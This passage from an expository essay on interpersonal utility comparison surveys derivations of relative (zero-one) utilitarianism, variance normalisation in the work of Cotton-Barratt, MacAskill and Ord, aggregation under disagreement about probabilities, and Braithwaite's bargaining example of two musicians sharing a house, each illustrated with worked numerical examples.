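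The weakened axioms still exclude a lot of information that might be relevant. Suppose we add a compromise worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.9 to Ben on their zero–one scales. It is comparable to A, B, C and D, so it can't affect how society ranks them. Yet no lottery over the four is nearly as good for both people at once, and one might think such an attractive compromise is evidence about what a fair trade-off looks like.

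A weaker requirement is to ignore an option only if a *single* lottery over the others is exactly as good as that option for everyone. Economists call such an option redundant. Peitler and Schlag show that this requirement isn't enough to single out the zero–one rule. Their counterexample is a rule that adds one to each person's zero–one utility, picks the lottery that maximises the product of these sums, and uses each person's sum under that lottery as their weight. On the original menu, this gives Ann a weight of 1.45 and Ben 1.61. Adding the compromise makes the weights equal. The weaker requirement allows this change, so the theorems depend on ignoring every option that stays within people's ranges.

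### Why Ann and Ben get equal weights

The proof for menu-contingent utilitarianism uses what Peitler and Schlag call polar options, which are best for one person and worst for everyone else. In the example, A is polar for Ann and C for Ben.

Suppose society is indifferent between A and C when they are the only options. B and D are comparable to A and C, so adding them doesn't change this indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks the four options by a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. A gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, while C gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, so society can be indifferent between them only if the weights are equal. Therefore w = 1, and society ranks B first.

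We still have to show that A and C tie. Anonymity alone doesn't establish this, because a rule might favour A itself, for example as the status quo. The proof rules out such favouritism by moving the preferences from one pair of options to another.

1. Suppose society finds A at least as good as C. Exchange Ann's and Ben's preferences, so that Ann now prefers C and Ben prefers A. By anonymity, society still finds A at least as good as C.
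2. Take two options from outside the menu, A′ and C′. By IIA, we can assume that Ann and Ben both find A′ exactly as good as A, and C′ exactly as good as C. Add the copies to the menu. They are comparable, so A is still at least as good as C. By the Pareto condition each copy ties with its original, so A′ is at least as good as C′.
3. Remove A and C. They are comparable to their copies, so A′ remains at least as good as C′.
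4. With A and C off the menu, IIA lets us change what Ann and Ben think of them. Make A exactly as good as C′ for both people, and C exactly as good as A′. Put A and C back on the menu. Now C is at least as good as A. Then remove A′ and C′.
5. Ann prefers C′ to A′, so she now prefers A to C, and Ben prefers C to A. These are the preferences we started with. Society therefore also finds C at least as good as A in the original situation, and the two options tie.

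Most menus contain no polar options, but IIA lets us add some temporarily. We take unused options, assume preferences that make them polar without extending anyone's range, add them to show that the weights are equal, and then remove them. The number 2n + 4 arises because the proof compares three options at a time, needs up to n + 1 more to keep everyone's range fixed, and uses n polar options. With fewer than 2n + 1 possible options the theorems fail, because every option may be the only best or only worst one for somebody. No option is then comparable to the rest, so the axioms don't connect the situation to others in which the weights are known.

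For setting-contingent utilitarianism, the same argument starts from a menu that contains every possible option, where the two scales coincide. Menu independence then extends the result to smaller menus.

Someone who thinks that Ann gets ten times as much out of her range as Ben gets out of his will object to step 1. On this view, A is better than C at first because Ann prefers it. After the exchange, C is better because Ann now prefers C and keeps her greater capacity for enjoyment. Anonymity requires the same ranking in both cases. Because the rule's only inputs are preferences, anonymity requires more than impartiality: it also excludes any difference in capacity that preferences don't reveal. Peitler and Schlag show that without anonymity, any fixed positive weights on the zero–one utilities satisfy the remaining axioms. The independence axioms therefore make only the ends of people's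 scales matter, and anonymity makes the distance between those ends count equally for everyone.

### The menu or the whole setting

The theorems don't determine which of the two scales to use. Peitler and Schlag recommend the scale based on the menu for bargaining, where they think options nobody would agree to should not count. For public policy they recommend the one based on the whole setting, because governments often make a series of yes-or-no decisions and should make them consistently. They don't want planners to tailor the context to each case, because planners could then justify almost any decision.

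One of their examples shows the effect of the wider scale. A monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans price discrimination, everyone pays $30. Economists usually judge such a ban by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price. The ban reduces the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. Total consumer surplus rises, so this measure favours the ban.

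Setting-contingent utilitarianism instead measures each group's surplus as a fraction of what it would be if the product were sold at cost. The ban lowers the students' fraction from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, the students' loss outweighs the adults' gain, so the ban is a mistake. The ban is an improvement if fewer than about 29% of the customers are students.

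Both calculations require a judgement about weights. Total surplus counts a dollar the same for everybody. The zero–one rule instead assumes that being able to buy the product at cost, rather than not at all, is worth the same to every customer. If adults want the product more, that assumption is wrong.

### Equal ranges in other derivations

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the zero–one rule in a much simpler framework. Like Harsanyi, they consider only one set of preferences. They measure how strongly someone prefers p to q by the difference between the two on that person's zero–one scale. The person would accept that much less chance of their best option, and that much more of their worst, to have p instead of q. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength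 and everyone else is indifferent.

Ann prefers A to C by a full point and Ben prefers C to A by a full point, so the axiom gives a tie and therefore equal weights. The same holds whenever their opposing preferences have the same strength d, because indifference means that Ann's weight times d equals Ben's weight times d. Karni and Weymark also prove that such a pair of lotteries exists if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

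Here the fairness axiom contains the equal-range assumption. If we measured strength of preference on some other vNM scale, the same proof would give equal weights on that scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not, and they follow Robbins in treating this as an ethical principle. They also call their arguments for the measure contentious. They do, however, refute Mongin and d'Aspremont's claim that one can't derive equal weights without an axiom connecting different sets of preferences.

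Edi Karni's earlier derivation, published in 1998, makes an even stronger assumption. As Karni and Weymark describe it, Karni assumes that people who have the same chance of getting their own best option, and otherwise get their own worst, all have the same utility. This equates people's utility levels at both ends of the scale, as Hausman did, and not just the distance between the ends. Society must then be indifferent when one person's gain equals another's loss on this common scale.

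In *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000), Uzi Segal studied the division of a bundle of resources. He kept people's preferences fixed and varied the bundle, whereas most other derivations keep the options fixed and vary the preferences. Taken literally, the title's principle would be enough to equalise the weights. A dictatorship that gives everything to one person is best for that person and worst for everyone else, so it is a polar option, and treating all such options as equally bad gives every person's utility range the same weight.

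Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, start from a planner's choices instead of a principle of fairness. Suppose the planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ben's worst option to his best. The planner's marginal rate of substitution between Ann and Ben is the number of percentage points that must then move from Ann's best option to her worst to leave the planner indifferent. Börgers and Choo prove that this rate equals the ratio of Ben's weight to Ann's, which is w. A planner who adds the original numbers in the table, where w = 0.1, would take at most a tenth of a point from Ann to give Ben a full point.

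Three axioms then force every such rate to be 1. Separability means that the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't, for example, give extra weight to people whose tastes differ from everyone else's. Invariance means that changes in preferences about redundant options don't affect the rates. Given separability and a sufficiently rich set of possible preferences, invariance makes each person's weight constant, so the planner can't penalise someone for tastes the planner considers bad. Anonymity then makes these constants equal.

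Börgers and Choo's equal-range assumption enters through anonymity, which sets the rate at which the planner trades one person's chances against another's to 1. Measuring everything in chances of the best and worst options does not by itself assume the zero–one scale, because the rate could still be any positive number. Their theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it covers only a specially constructed set of preferences. They leave open whether a natural derivation exists for all vNM preferences. They offer the axioms only as a possible description of how planners choose and make no moral claim for them.

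Dhillon and Mertens require independence only of redundant options, and add a mild monotonicity axiom and a continuity axiom. Börgers and Choo explain that small changes in preferences can abruptly change the social ranking. Suppose Ann's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, while Ben's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. The middle option wins however small a positive ε is, but all three tie at ε = 0. Graciela Chichilnisky proved that every anonymous rule that respects unanimity has some discontinuity. Dhillon and Mertens therefore use a weaker and more intricate continuity condition. They still need some such condition, because without one a person's weight could depend on how many other people have the same preferences.

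Dhillon and Mertens also say that the scale should cover a set of options containing everyone's best and worst alternatives, "limited only by feasibility and justice" (quoted in Brandl 2020, *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*). If Ben's dearest wish is to own everyone else, including that option would stretch his utility range and reduce his influence on all other questions. Excluding it as unjust restores some of that influence, so a moral judgement about which options count helps set the scale before anyone's utilities are added.

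### Ignoring options that everyone could improve on

Arrow considered the zero–one rule in 1951 and called it "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that are plainly inferior can affect the result. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid this problem by computing each person's range over the Pareto frontier. The frontier consists of the lotteries that are undominated, meaning that no other lottery makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Their formula for the average welfare of an option x is

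V(x) = (1/n) × Σ (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ),

where Mᵢ and mᵢ are person i's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier. The inefficiency of x is the gap between V(x) and the highest value that V takes.

In the original example, the frontier consists of A, B and the lotteries between them. On the frontier, Ann does worst at B and Ben does worst at A, so A gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, B gives the reverse, and the two options tie. This corresponds to w = 0.9, the threshold mentioned at the start. C has an inefficiency of about 0.06, and D's is exactly ten times as large, about 0.56. Adding E or F has no effect, because both are dominated.

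Gonczarowski and Segev want to measure how inefficient an option is, not just rank options. They require versions of the Pareto condition and anonymity. The inefficiency of a lottery must equal the expected inefficiency of its outcomes, and some option must have an inefficiency of zero. Making several independent copies of a society must leave the differences in inefficiency unchanged. Removing options must also preserve these differences, as long as each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good for them as before. These axioms determine the measure except for the choice of a single unit, which applies to all situations.

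Gonczarowski and Segev use the zero–one scale to assess random serial dictatorship, a procedure in which people choose objects one after another in random order. They prove that among mechanisms that use only people's rankings and give them no reason to lie, none has a worst-case inefficiency more than 28% below that of random serial dictatorship.

Their independence axiom already singles out the ends of the frontier, and anonymity again makes the distance between those ends count equally for each person. The rule also doesn't stop all manipulation. Suppose someone proposes an option worth 10.01 to Ann and −99 to Ben on their original scales. This option is undominated because no other option is as good for Ann. It stretches Ben's range a hundredfold, so A now beats B by a wide margin.

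Dominated options can also contain the information we need. In the sick child's case, the zero–one rule gave the right answer only after we added alternatives in which a healthy child dies. If those alternatives are otherwise the same as y, y dominates them, so the frontier rule excludes them and still gives the wrong answer.

### When people disagree about probabilities

Everyone accepts the probabilities in a lottery, but in many real decisions people disagree about what is likely as well as about what is good. Economists usually describe such decisions with Leonard Savage's theory, in which each person assigns their own probabilities to the possible states of the world and uses them to maximise expected utility.

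Harsanyi's approach fails in this setting. Brandl reports a 1995 theorem by Mongin. If society also maximises expected utility, using its own probabilities, and satisfies the Pareto condition, then its preferences must coincide with those of a single person, unless everyone has the same beliefs or everyone has the same utility function.

Mongin blamed the Pareto condition, because people can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. Brandl gives a numerical example, put here in terms of the weather. Carol is 90% sure that it will rain, and Dan is 90% sure that it won't. A gamble gives Carol's favourite outcome if it rains and Dan's if it stays dry. Each values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. A safe compromise is worth 0.9 to Carol and 0.8 to Dan. Both give the gamble an expected utility of 0.9, so Carol is indifferent and Dan prefers the gamble, which makes the gamble better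 by the Pareto condition. But they like the gamble only because each expects to win it. If they agreed on any probability of rain between 20% and 90%, both would prefer the compromise.

Brandl's rule averages people's beliefs, adds up their zero–one utilities, and ranks options by the expected value of that sum. In the example, the average probability of rain is 50%, so the gamble is worth 0.5 to each person, for a total of 1, while the compromise totals 1.7. A rule that Yves Sprumont derived in 2019 instead calculates each person's expected utility from their own beliefs, which gives the gamble 1.8 and the compromise 1.7. Sprumont's rule respects the Pareto condition, which Brandl's violates, but only Brandl's gives society a single set of beliefs to act on. Brandl's rule seems the better choice here, since Carol and Dan can't both be right about the weather.

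He derives the rule from six axioms, for at least three people and four outcomes. Under the most distinctive one, if society is indifferent between two options and someone who was indifferent about everything acquires preferences, society should now side with that person, provided that both assign the same probabilities to each option's outcomes. This proviso prevents a spurious agreement like the one between Carol and Dan from determining society's preference. Together with continuity and two minor conditions, the axiom makes each person's weights depend only on that person's own preferences. Independence of redundant options makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal.

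Brandl says anonymity is one cause of the equal ranges. Without it, each person could have a different fixed weight, which might suit a decision with far-reaching consequences for some people and minor ones for others. Someone would then have to choose the weights, which he calls a "non-trivial ethical challenge".

Averaging beliefs also has a weakness, which Brandl illustrates with an example similar to one by Mongin and Marcus Pivato. Two people consider bets on a race between three horses that they think equally good. One bet pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins, and the other pays if horse 3 wins. One person privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so the average is also one half and the two bets tie. But their combined information makes it certain that horse 3 will win. They would get the right answer by multiplying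 the probabilities instead of averaging them, or by talking before they bet, as long as each trusts what the other has learned.

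## Equalising the spread of utilities

The zero–one rule sets a person's unit using only their best and worst options. In the original example, this means it doesn't reflect a difference between Ann and Ben. Ben likes two of the four options and doesn't care for the other two, while Ann loves A and finds the other three nearly worthless. To take all the options into account, we can choose a measure of how spread out a person's utilities are and divide their utilities by it, which gives everyone the same spread.

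Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare five such rules with the zero–one rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. In the table, m is the mean of a person's utilities over the n options, med is the median, and abs() is the absolute value. The figures start from the zero–one utilities for options A, B, C and D, which are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 for Ann and 0, 1, 1 and 0 for Ben.

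| Rule | Spread that the rule equalises | Ann | Ben | Ben's weight w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max–mean | max u − m | 0.725 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| Mean–min | m − min u | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Variance | √[(1/n) Σ (u(x) − m)²] | 0.421 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | (1/n) Σ abs(u(x) − med) | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Mean absolute difference | average of abs(u(x) − u(y)) over all pairs of options | 0.517 | 0.667 | 0.78 |

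Ben's weight is Ann's spread divided by his, because the larger someone's spread, the more the rule shrinks their utilities. B wins only if Ben's weight is above 0.9, so max–mean picks B and the other four rules pick A. As with the zero–one rule, starting from other scales would give the same weights.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the formula in the table gives its square root, the standard deviation. Equalising one across people equalises the other, but the rescaling divides by the standard deviation.

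Mean–min is the same rule as Sen's unit-sum if everyone faces the same number of options. Once the worst option is at 0, the utilities of n options add up to n times their mean, so fixing the total also fixes the mean. Sepielli raised max–mean as an alternative, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced the other three rules. In the example, the median rule happens to agree with mean–min because half of each person's options tie for worst, so the worst utility is also a median.

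### Lopsided and polarised preferences

Most of the paper is about moral theories rather than people. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might compare options by how strongly each theory favours them, giving more weight to the theories they find more credible. But a theory's scale has an arbitrary unit, just as a person's utilities do, and a careless choice of unit can let one theory determine every decision.

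Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. If we assume that the two agree about how much is at stake in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines nearly every choice about population in a world of billions, because the stakes it assigns grow with the number of people. Average utilitarianism determines nearly all of these choices if we instead assume that the two agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a rule that favours neither theory, and call this aim the principle of equal say.

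Max–mean and mean–min do badly by this standard. If Ann's preferences are reversed, her utilities for A, B, C and D become 0, 0.9, 1 and 1, and she dreads A as strongly as she used to want it. Ben's weight then drops from 1.45 to 0.55 under max–mean and rises from 0.55 to 1.45 under mean–min. The other rules don't change his weight. So max–mean gives more weight to people who dread one option than to people who long for one, and mean–min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat these opposite preferences differently, and reject both rules.

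Max–mean has some justification. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* points out that the distance from the mean to the maximum is how much utility an agent who knew nothing of its own utility function would give up to learn it, since without that knowledge it could only choose at random and get the mean. Max–mean therefore gives everyone the same stake in getting their favourite option instead of a random one. This explains why the rule amplifies the upside-down Ann, who would be fairly happy with a random option, but it doesn't make it fair to count her small loss as much as anyone else's.

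Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a different example against the zero–one rule. Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a version of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the zero–one scale, lying is as bad under the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so she must not lie, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%.

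This happens because nearly all options fall at one end or the other of the absolutist theory's scale, so any choice about whether to lie spans its whole range. Most of the utilitarian theory's range covers catastrophes that hardly ever come up. Equalising the variance therefore shrinks the absolutist theory's range relative to the utilitarian one, as do the rules based on the median and on pairs of options. Ben's utilities are polarised in the same way. Half his options are at each end of his range, which gives him the largest variance possible for that range, so variance normalisation gives him less weight than the zero–one rule does.

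A single extreme option can still distort the scale when we equalise variance. Suppose we add option E again, worth 0 to Ann and −99 to Ben on his original scale. If all five options count equally, Ben's step from A to B is worth about 1% of Ann's step from B to A, much as it is under the zero–one rule. Equalising variance limits E's effect only if unlikely options count for less. If E has a weight of one in a million and the other four options share the rest equally, Ben's original unit is worth 0.82 of Ann's range, close to the 0.84 it was worth without E. The zero–one rule can't make this adjustment while E is on the list.

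### Equal say as distance from indifference

Appeals to cases rule out all but three rules, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also try to define equal say precisely. Someone who is indifferent among all the options never affects the result, so we can measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference.

Ann's four utilities are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, (1, 0.1, 0, 0). The points that represent indifference have four equal coordinates, and they form a line. The point on this line nearest to Ann has her mean, 0.275, in every place. By Pythagoras, her distance from it is

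√(0.725² + 0.175² + 0.275² + 0.275²) = 0.84.

The point of indifference nearest to Ben's utilities has 0.5 for every option, and his distance from it is 1. Multiplying his utilities by 0.84 puts both people at the same distance from indifference. This distance always equals the standard deviation times √n. The paper leaves out the √n, which makes no difference when everyone faces the same options. So on this definition, variance normalisation is the only rule that gives everyone an equal say.

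Other measures of distance support other rules. City-block distance adds up the gaps option by option. The nearest point of indifference is then at the median, so equal distance means equal total absolute deviation from the median. If we count only the largest gap, the nearest point lies halfway between a person's best and worst utilities, at a distance of half their range. Equalising that distance gives the zero–one rule. Infinitely many measures lie between these two, but none of the natural ones supports max–mean or mean–min.

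Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for the Pythagorean measure on the grounds that only it treats all directions in the space alike, though they admit that preferring it may be a matter of mathematical taste. It is hard to see what the geometry has to do with influence. Someone who raises one option by a unit moves a distance of 1, and someone who raises two options by a unit each moves √2. Nothing about influence explains why the second person should have used √2 units of it rather than 2.

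### Equal say as voting power

The paper's other definition comes from the theory of voting, where a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the election, assuming all the ways other people might vote are equally likely.

Suppose we have added up everybody else's utilities, option A is slightly ahead of B, and we now add Ben's with a tiny weight p. B overtakes A only if A's lead is smaller than about p times the gap between B and A in Ben's utilities. If we know nothing about the other people, all very small leads are about equally likely, so Ben's chance of reversing the order is proportional to his gap. The same goes for every other pair of options, so his overall chance of changing the result is proportional to the sum of his gaps over all pairs. Normalising by the mean absolute difference gives everyone the same chance. The sum is 4 for Ben and 3.1 for Ann, so Ben's weight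 should be 0.78 times Ann's.

Ben may also care how much he gains when he changes the result. If he reverses the order of A and B, he gains the gap between them on his own scale. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives the square of each gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance. The squares add up to 4 for Ben and 2.83 for Ann. Giving Ben a weight of w multiplies both his chance and his gain by w, so we need 4w² = 2.83, and w is again 0.84.

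This argument works only if we measure Ben's gain on the same scale that the rule is constructing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues present this as a requirement of consistency, and prove that only variance normalisation satisfies it. The requirement is reasonable if the normalised scale is the only one there is. But someone who thinks that Ann really gets more out of her range than Ben gets out of his will deny that equal gains on this scale are really equal. The proof also assumes that options are available independently of one another, although they often come in groups, like the dishes at a particular restaurant.

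Variance normalisation is the only rule in the table that both definitions can support. It also follows from what the authors consider the most natural way to spell out each definition, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best rule of this type. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three people, is more downbeat and concedes that in a sense the work failed because it didn't produce a clear winner. The tentative conclusion seems about right as a comparison within this family. The paper deliberately leaves open the separate question of whether one should equalise any measure of spread at all.

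### When the utilities belong to people

The mathematics stays the same if we replace theories with people. A theory with 30% credence plays the same part as 30% of the population. But the reasons for giving people an equal say are different from the reasons for giving theories one.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, accept Sepielli's point that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so nobody has grounds for complaint if Kantianism loses out in a calculation. They therefore defend equal say only for incomparable theories. If there is no fact about which of two theories has more at stake, a method that favoured either would be biased.

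When comparing people's utilities, fairness is itself a reason to equalise their spread. Philosophers imagine a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that maximising total utility would always give them their way. One might scale down the monster's utilities out of fairness to everyone else, while accepting that its preferences really are stronger. Or one might think that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and equalise the spreads to reach an agreement everyone can accept. One might also go further and claim that people's preferences really do have the same spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between these three reasons for equalising, and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

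A utilitarian needs the third claim, and it is less believable for people than for theories. Most of us know people who mind about nearly everything and people who mind about very little, but we have no everyday experience of theories differing in this way. Variance normalisation therefore faces the same objection as the zero–one rule.

Unlike theories, people can also lie about their preferences. In the example, A wins by 1 to 0.94 under variance normalisation. Suppose Ben pretends that he doesn't care for C. His reported utilities are then 0, 1, 0 and 0, which have a smaller standard deviation (0.433), so the rule gives him a weight of 0.97 and B wins. If Ann responds by claiming that B is worth nothing to her, A and B tie, with each person now reporting that they value only one option. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects the Pareto condition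 is vulnerable to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

### Scaling each decision or all of them together

Like the zero–one rule, every rule in the table has a narrow version, for the current menu, and a broad version, for all the decisions one might face. The narrow versions all produce cycles. When the menu has only two options, every spread in the table is a fixed multiple of the gap between a person's utilities for them, so adding up the scaled utilities again amounts to counting votes.

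Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories, which works equally well for a group of ten people.

| Option | Four people | Three people | Three people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B beats A by seven votes to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. When all three options are available, the ten people's utilities have equal spreads on any of these measures, and C wins with a total of 11, against 10 for B and 9 for A. Removing B makes A the winner, even though B would not have won.

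Broad scaling gives each person one weight for all decisions, so it can't produce cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it even more important that broad scaling lets a decision matter more to some people than to others. If Ben has a nut allergy, the choice of a restaurant may be one of his most serious decisions all week, while Ann hardly cares. Narrow scaling gives them equal stakes in this decision and in every other.

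To scale broadly, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the *expected* spread over the menus that might come up, just as they did with the range. They don't compute the spread over all conceivable options because how good an option is can depend on what else is available. For example, taking an apple can be worse when it is the last one in the basket, so that option has no single utility to include in the calculation.

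The probabilities of the menus come from what the authors call a fundamental prior, the credences someone has before taking any evidence into account. Using current credences would make the scale shift whenever someone learned something or made a decision. A person could then choose A knowing that, having done so, they would wish they had chosen B. A fixed prior avoids this, but it is almost impossible to apply, because one would have to know roughly where an option lies among everything one might ever have to choose from. The authors accept this difficulty, since they are trying to say which choice is correct and leave open what procedure people should follow in practice.

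### An option that is worst for everyone

The choice of prior can decide the result even in the small example. D is the worst option for both Ann and Ben, so it can never win. If we remove it and weight A, B and C equally, Ann's standard deviation rises from 0.421 to 0.450, because A is now one of three options instead of one of four. Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.471, because his options are no longer split evenly between top and bottom. His weight therefore rises from 0.84 to 0.95, and B now beats A by 1.05 to 1.

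The rules based on the median and on pairs of options also reverse their choice. With only three options, both match the zero–one rule and give Ben a weight of 1. His weight stays at 0.55 under mean–min and rises to 1.9 under max–mean, so these two rules keep their winners.

The zero–one rule was vulnerable only to options like E, which extend someone's range. Variance normalisation is vulnerable to options anywhere on the scale.

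Broad scaling replaces the question of whether D is on today's menu with the question of how often it turns up. Suppose that A, B and C are equally likely to be available and that D is r times as likely as each of them. If we weight every pair of options by how likely both are to be available, as the formula in the paper does, we get

w² = (1.82 + 1.01r) / (2 + 2r).

This gives 0.84 at r = 1 and 0.95 at r = 0, and the weight crosses the threshold of 0.9 when r is about 0.33. So A wins if D appears more than about a third as often as each of the other options, and B wins if it appears less often, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

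A single decision-maker has one prior, but different people may have different ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this creates no new problem, because anyone who aggregates the preferences of people with different beliefs has to settle on one set of probabilities anyway. This reply is only partly convincing. Carol and Dan could have checked a forecast when they disagreed about the weather, but a fundamental prior is by definition what someone has before seeing any evidence, so nothing comparable can settle a disagreement about how often D should turn up.

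### Duplicate options and unavoidable losses

*Moral Uncertainty* discusses the objection that the variance depends on how finely one divides the options. In the book's example, two theories over four options both have a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence for no good reason. Suppose Ann and Ben could carry out A on Monday or Tuesday, and neither minds which. Listing A twice raises Ben's weight to 0.97 and changes the winner to B. The second copy of A is a redundant option in the sense of Dhillon and Mertens, so variance normalisation with equally weighted options violates even their mild independence condition.

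MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that each option needs a size, or measure. If A has a quarter of the total measure, its Monday and Tuesday versions share that quarter. The mean and variance then stay the same however often we subdivide the options.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, grants that this works for dividing an option but not for adding one. Suppose a second supplier offers to deliver A on identical terms. The two offers together have a larger share of the prior than the first had alone. If we compute the variance over the available options, Ben's weight may change, even though nobody cares who the supplier is.

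Gustafsson's main objection is that narrow variance normalisation can lead someone to a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every moral theory they take seriously. Suppose someone finds two theories equally plausible and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the argument supported and 1 according to the other. With two options, narrow variance normalisation reduces to the zero–one rule and recommends the option that the more credible theory ranks higher, so this person will take the risky option whichever theory the argument supports. According to each theory, that plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4.

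A group can have a similar problem even when nobody changes their mind. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal gives two of them a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different person losing each time. Narrow scaling approves every proposal by two to one, which leaves everyone 1 worse off than if they had rejected all three. Broad scaling rejects all three, because by symmetry the three people have equal weights and each proposal totals −1. More generally, if everyone has a fixed positive weight and each choice maximises the weighted sum, no other series of choices can be better for everyone.

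Gustafsson doesn't think broad scaling saves the rule for moral theories. Some theories, such as total utilitarianism, put no limit on how good or bad an option can be, and their variance over all possible options may be undefined. A measure helps if it gives extreme options little enough weight, and *Moral Uncertainty* counts it as an advantage that variance normalisation can then handle many unbounded theories. But if the measure is just the person's current credence about which options will be available, Gustafsson says, the original problems return. If the measure is their fundamental prior, what they should do today depends on credences they had in the past, which he finds implausible. He also agrees with Marcus Pivato's 2022 review that *Moral Uncertainty* never justifies the measure, and he calls the measure an ad hoc addition that the theory needs in order to work.

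The objection about past credences has less force for people, since a group could adopt a fixed distribution over menus as part of its constitution and keep to it. Pivato's complaint is harder to answer. Ben's weight falls towards 0 if the distribution is concentrated nearly entirely on C and D, between which only he has a preference, and grows without limit if it is concentrated nearly entirely on B and C, between which only Ann has a preference. Intermediate distributions yield every weight in between, so whoever chooses the distribution can give Ben any positive weight.

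## Letting a bargaining problem set the scale

A distribution over menus is hard to agree on, but Ann and Ben may find it easier to agree on what will happen if they can't reach a decision. Game theorists describe a bargaining problem by a feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities the two people could bring about by agreeing on an option or a lottery, and a disagreement point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. The disagreement point sets the zero for each person's utility. The feasible set shows how much utility Ann has to give up for each unit Ben gains, and several rules turn this into an exchange rate between their utilities.

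### Two musicians in one house

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), he imagines two neighbours who can hear each other through the walls. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and both are free only from nine to ten in the evening. How should they divide the nights? Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, represent their preferences with these numbers:

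| Outcome | Luke | Matthew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

In any efficient plan, exactly one of them plays each night, so the dispute is about how many nights Matthew gets.

Howard Raiffa's 1953 scheme for such disputes starts with a contest in which each man tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can. It then raises both men's utilities by the same amount, as far as possible. Measuring who is ahead requires a common scale, so Raiffa made an early use of the zero–one rule. On the resulting scale, Luke is a ninth of a point behind if both play. He would be half a point behind if he stopped playing, and Matthew would fall behind if Matthew stopped, so both play. Raising both utilities equally from that outcome gives Matthew 16 nights out of 23.

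Braithwaite used the two men's available strategies to derive a different unit. A player's prudential strategy maximizes the utility he can be sure of, and his counter-prudential strategy keeps his opponent's utility as low as possible. Luke's prudential strategy is to play with probability 1/4, which guarantees him 3.25 on average. If Matthew sticks to his own prudential strategy, Luke can raise his utility to 5.46 by switching to his counter-prudential one, a gain of 2.21. Matthew gains 2.76 from the corresponding switch. Braithwaite assumed that these gains are equal, so four of Luke's units are worth five of Matthew's. With this unit, Raiffa's scheme gives Matthew 26 nights out of 43.

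One of Matthew's units counts for 0.8 of one of Luke's on Braithwaite's scale, but only 0.67 on Raiffa's. Matthew gets about 60% of the nights on Braithwaite's scale and 70% on Raiffa's. He gets more nights when his units count for less because this scheme equalises gains, and he then needs more nights to match Luke's gain. If we were adding up utilities instead, he would benefit from having his units count for more.

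Luce and Raiffa point out that strategies nobody would adopt can affect both scales, as option E did under the zero–one rule. One could delete irrelevant strategies first, but it isn't clear how to identify them. Luce and Raiffa also call Braithwaite's unit arbitrary, meaning that nobody has produced a decisive argument for it. Braithwaite had defended the unit mainly by the symmetry of a parabola. Suppes (1958), reviewing *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, doubted that this would persuade the two bachelors to take an arbitrator's advice. His doubt seems justified, because the men's preferences give us no reason to think that switching from caution to aggression benefits them equally.

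### Maximising the product of gains

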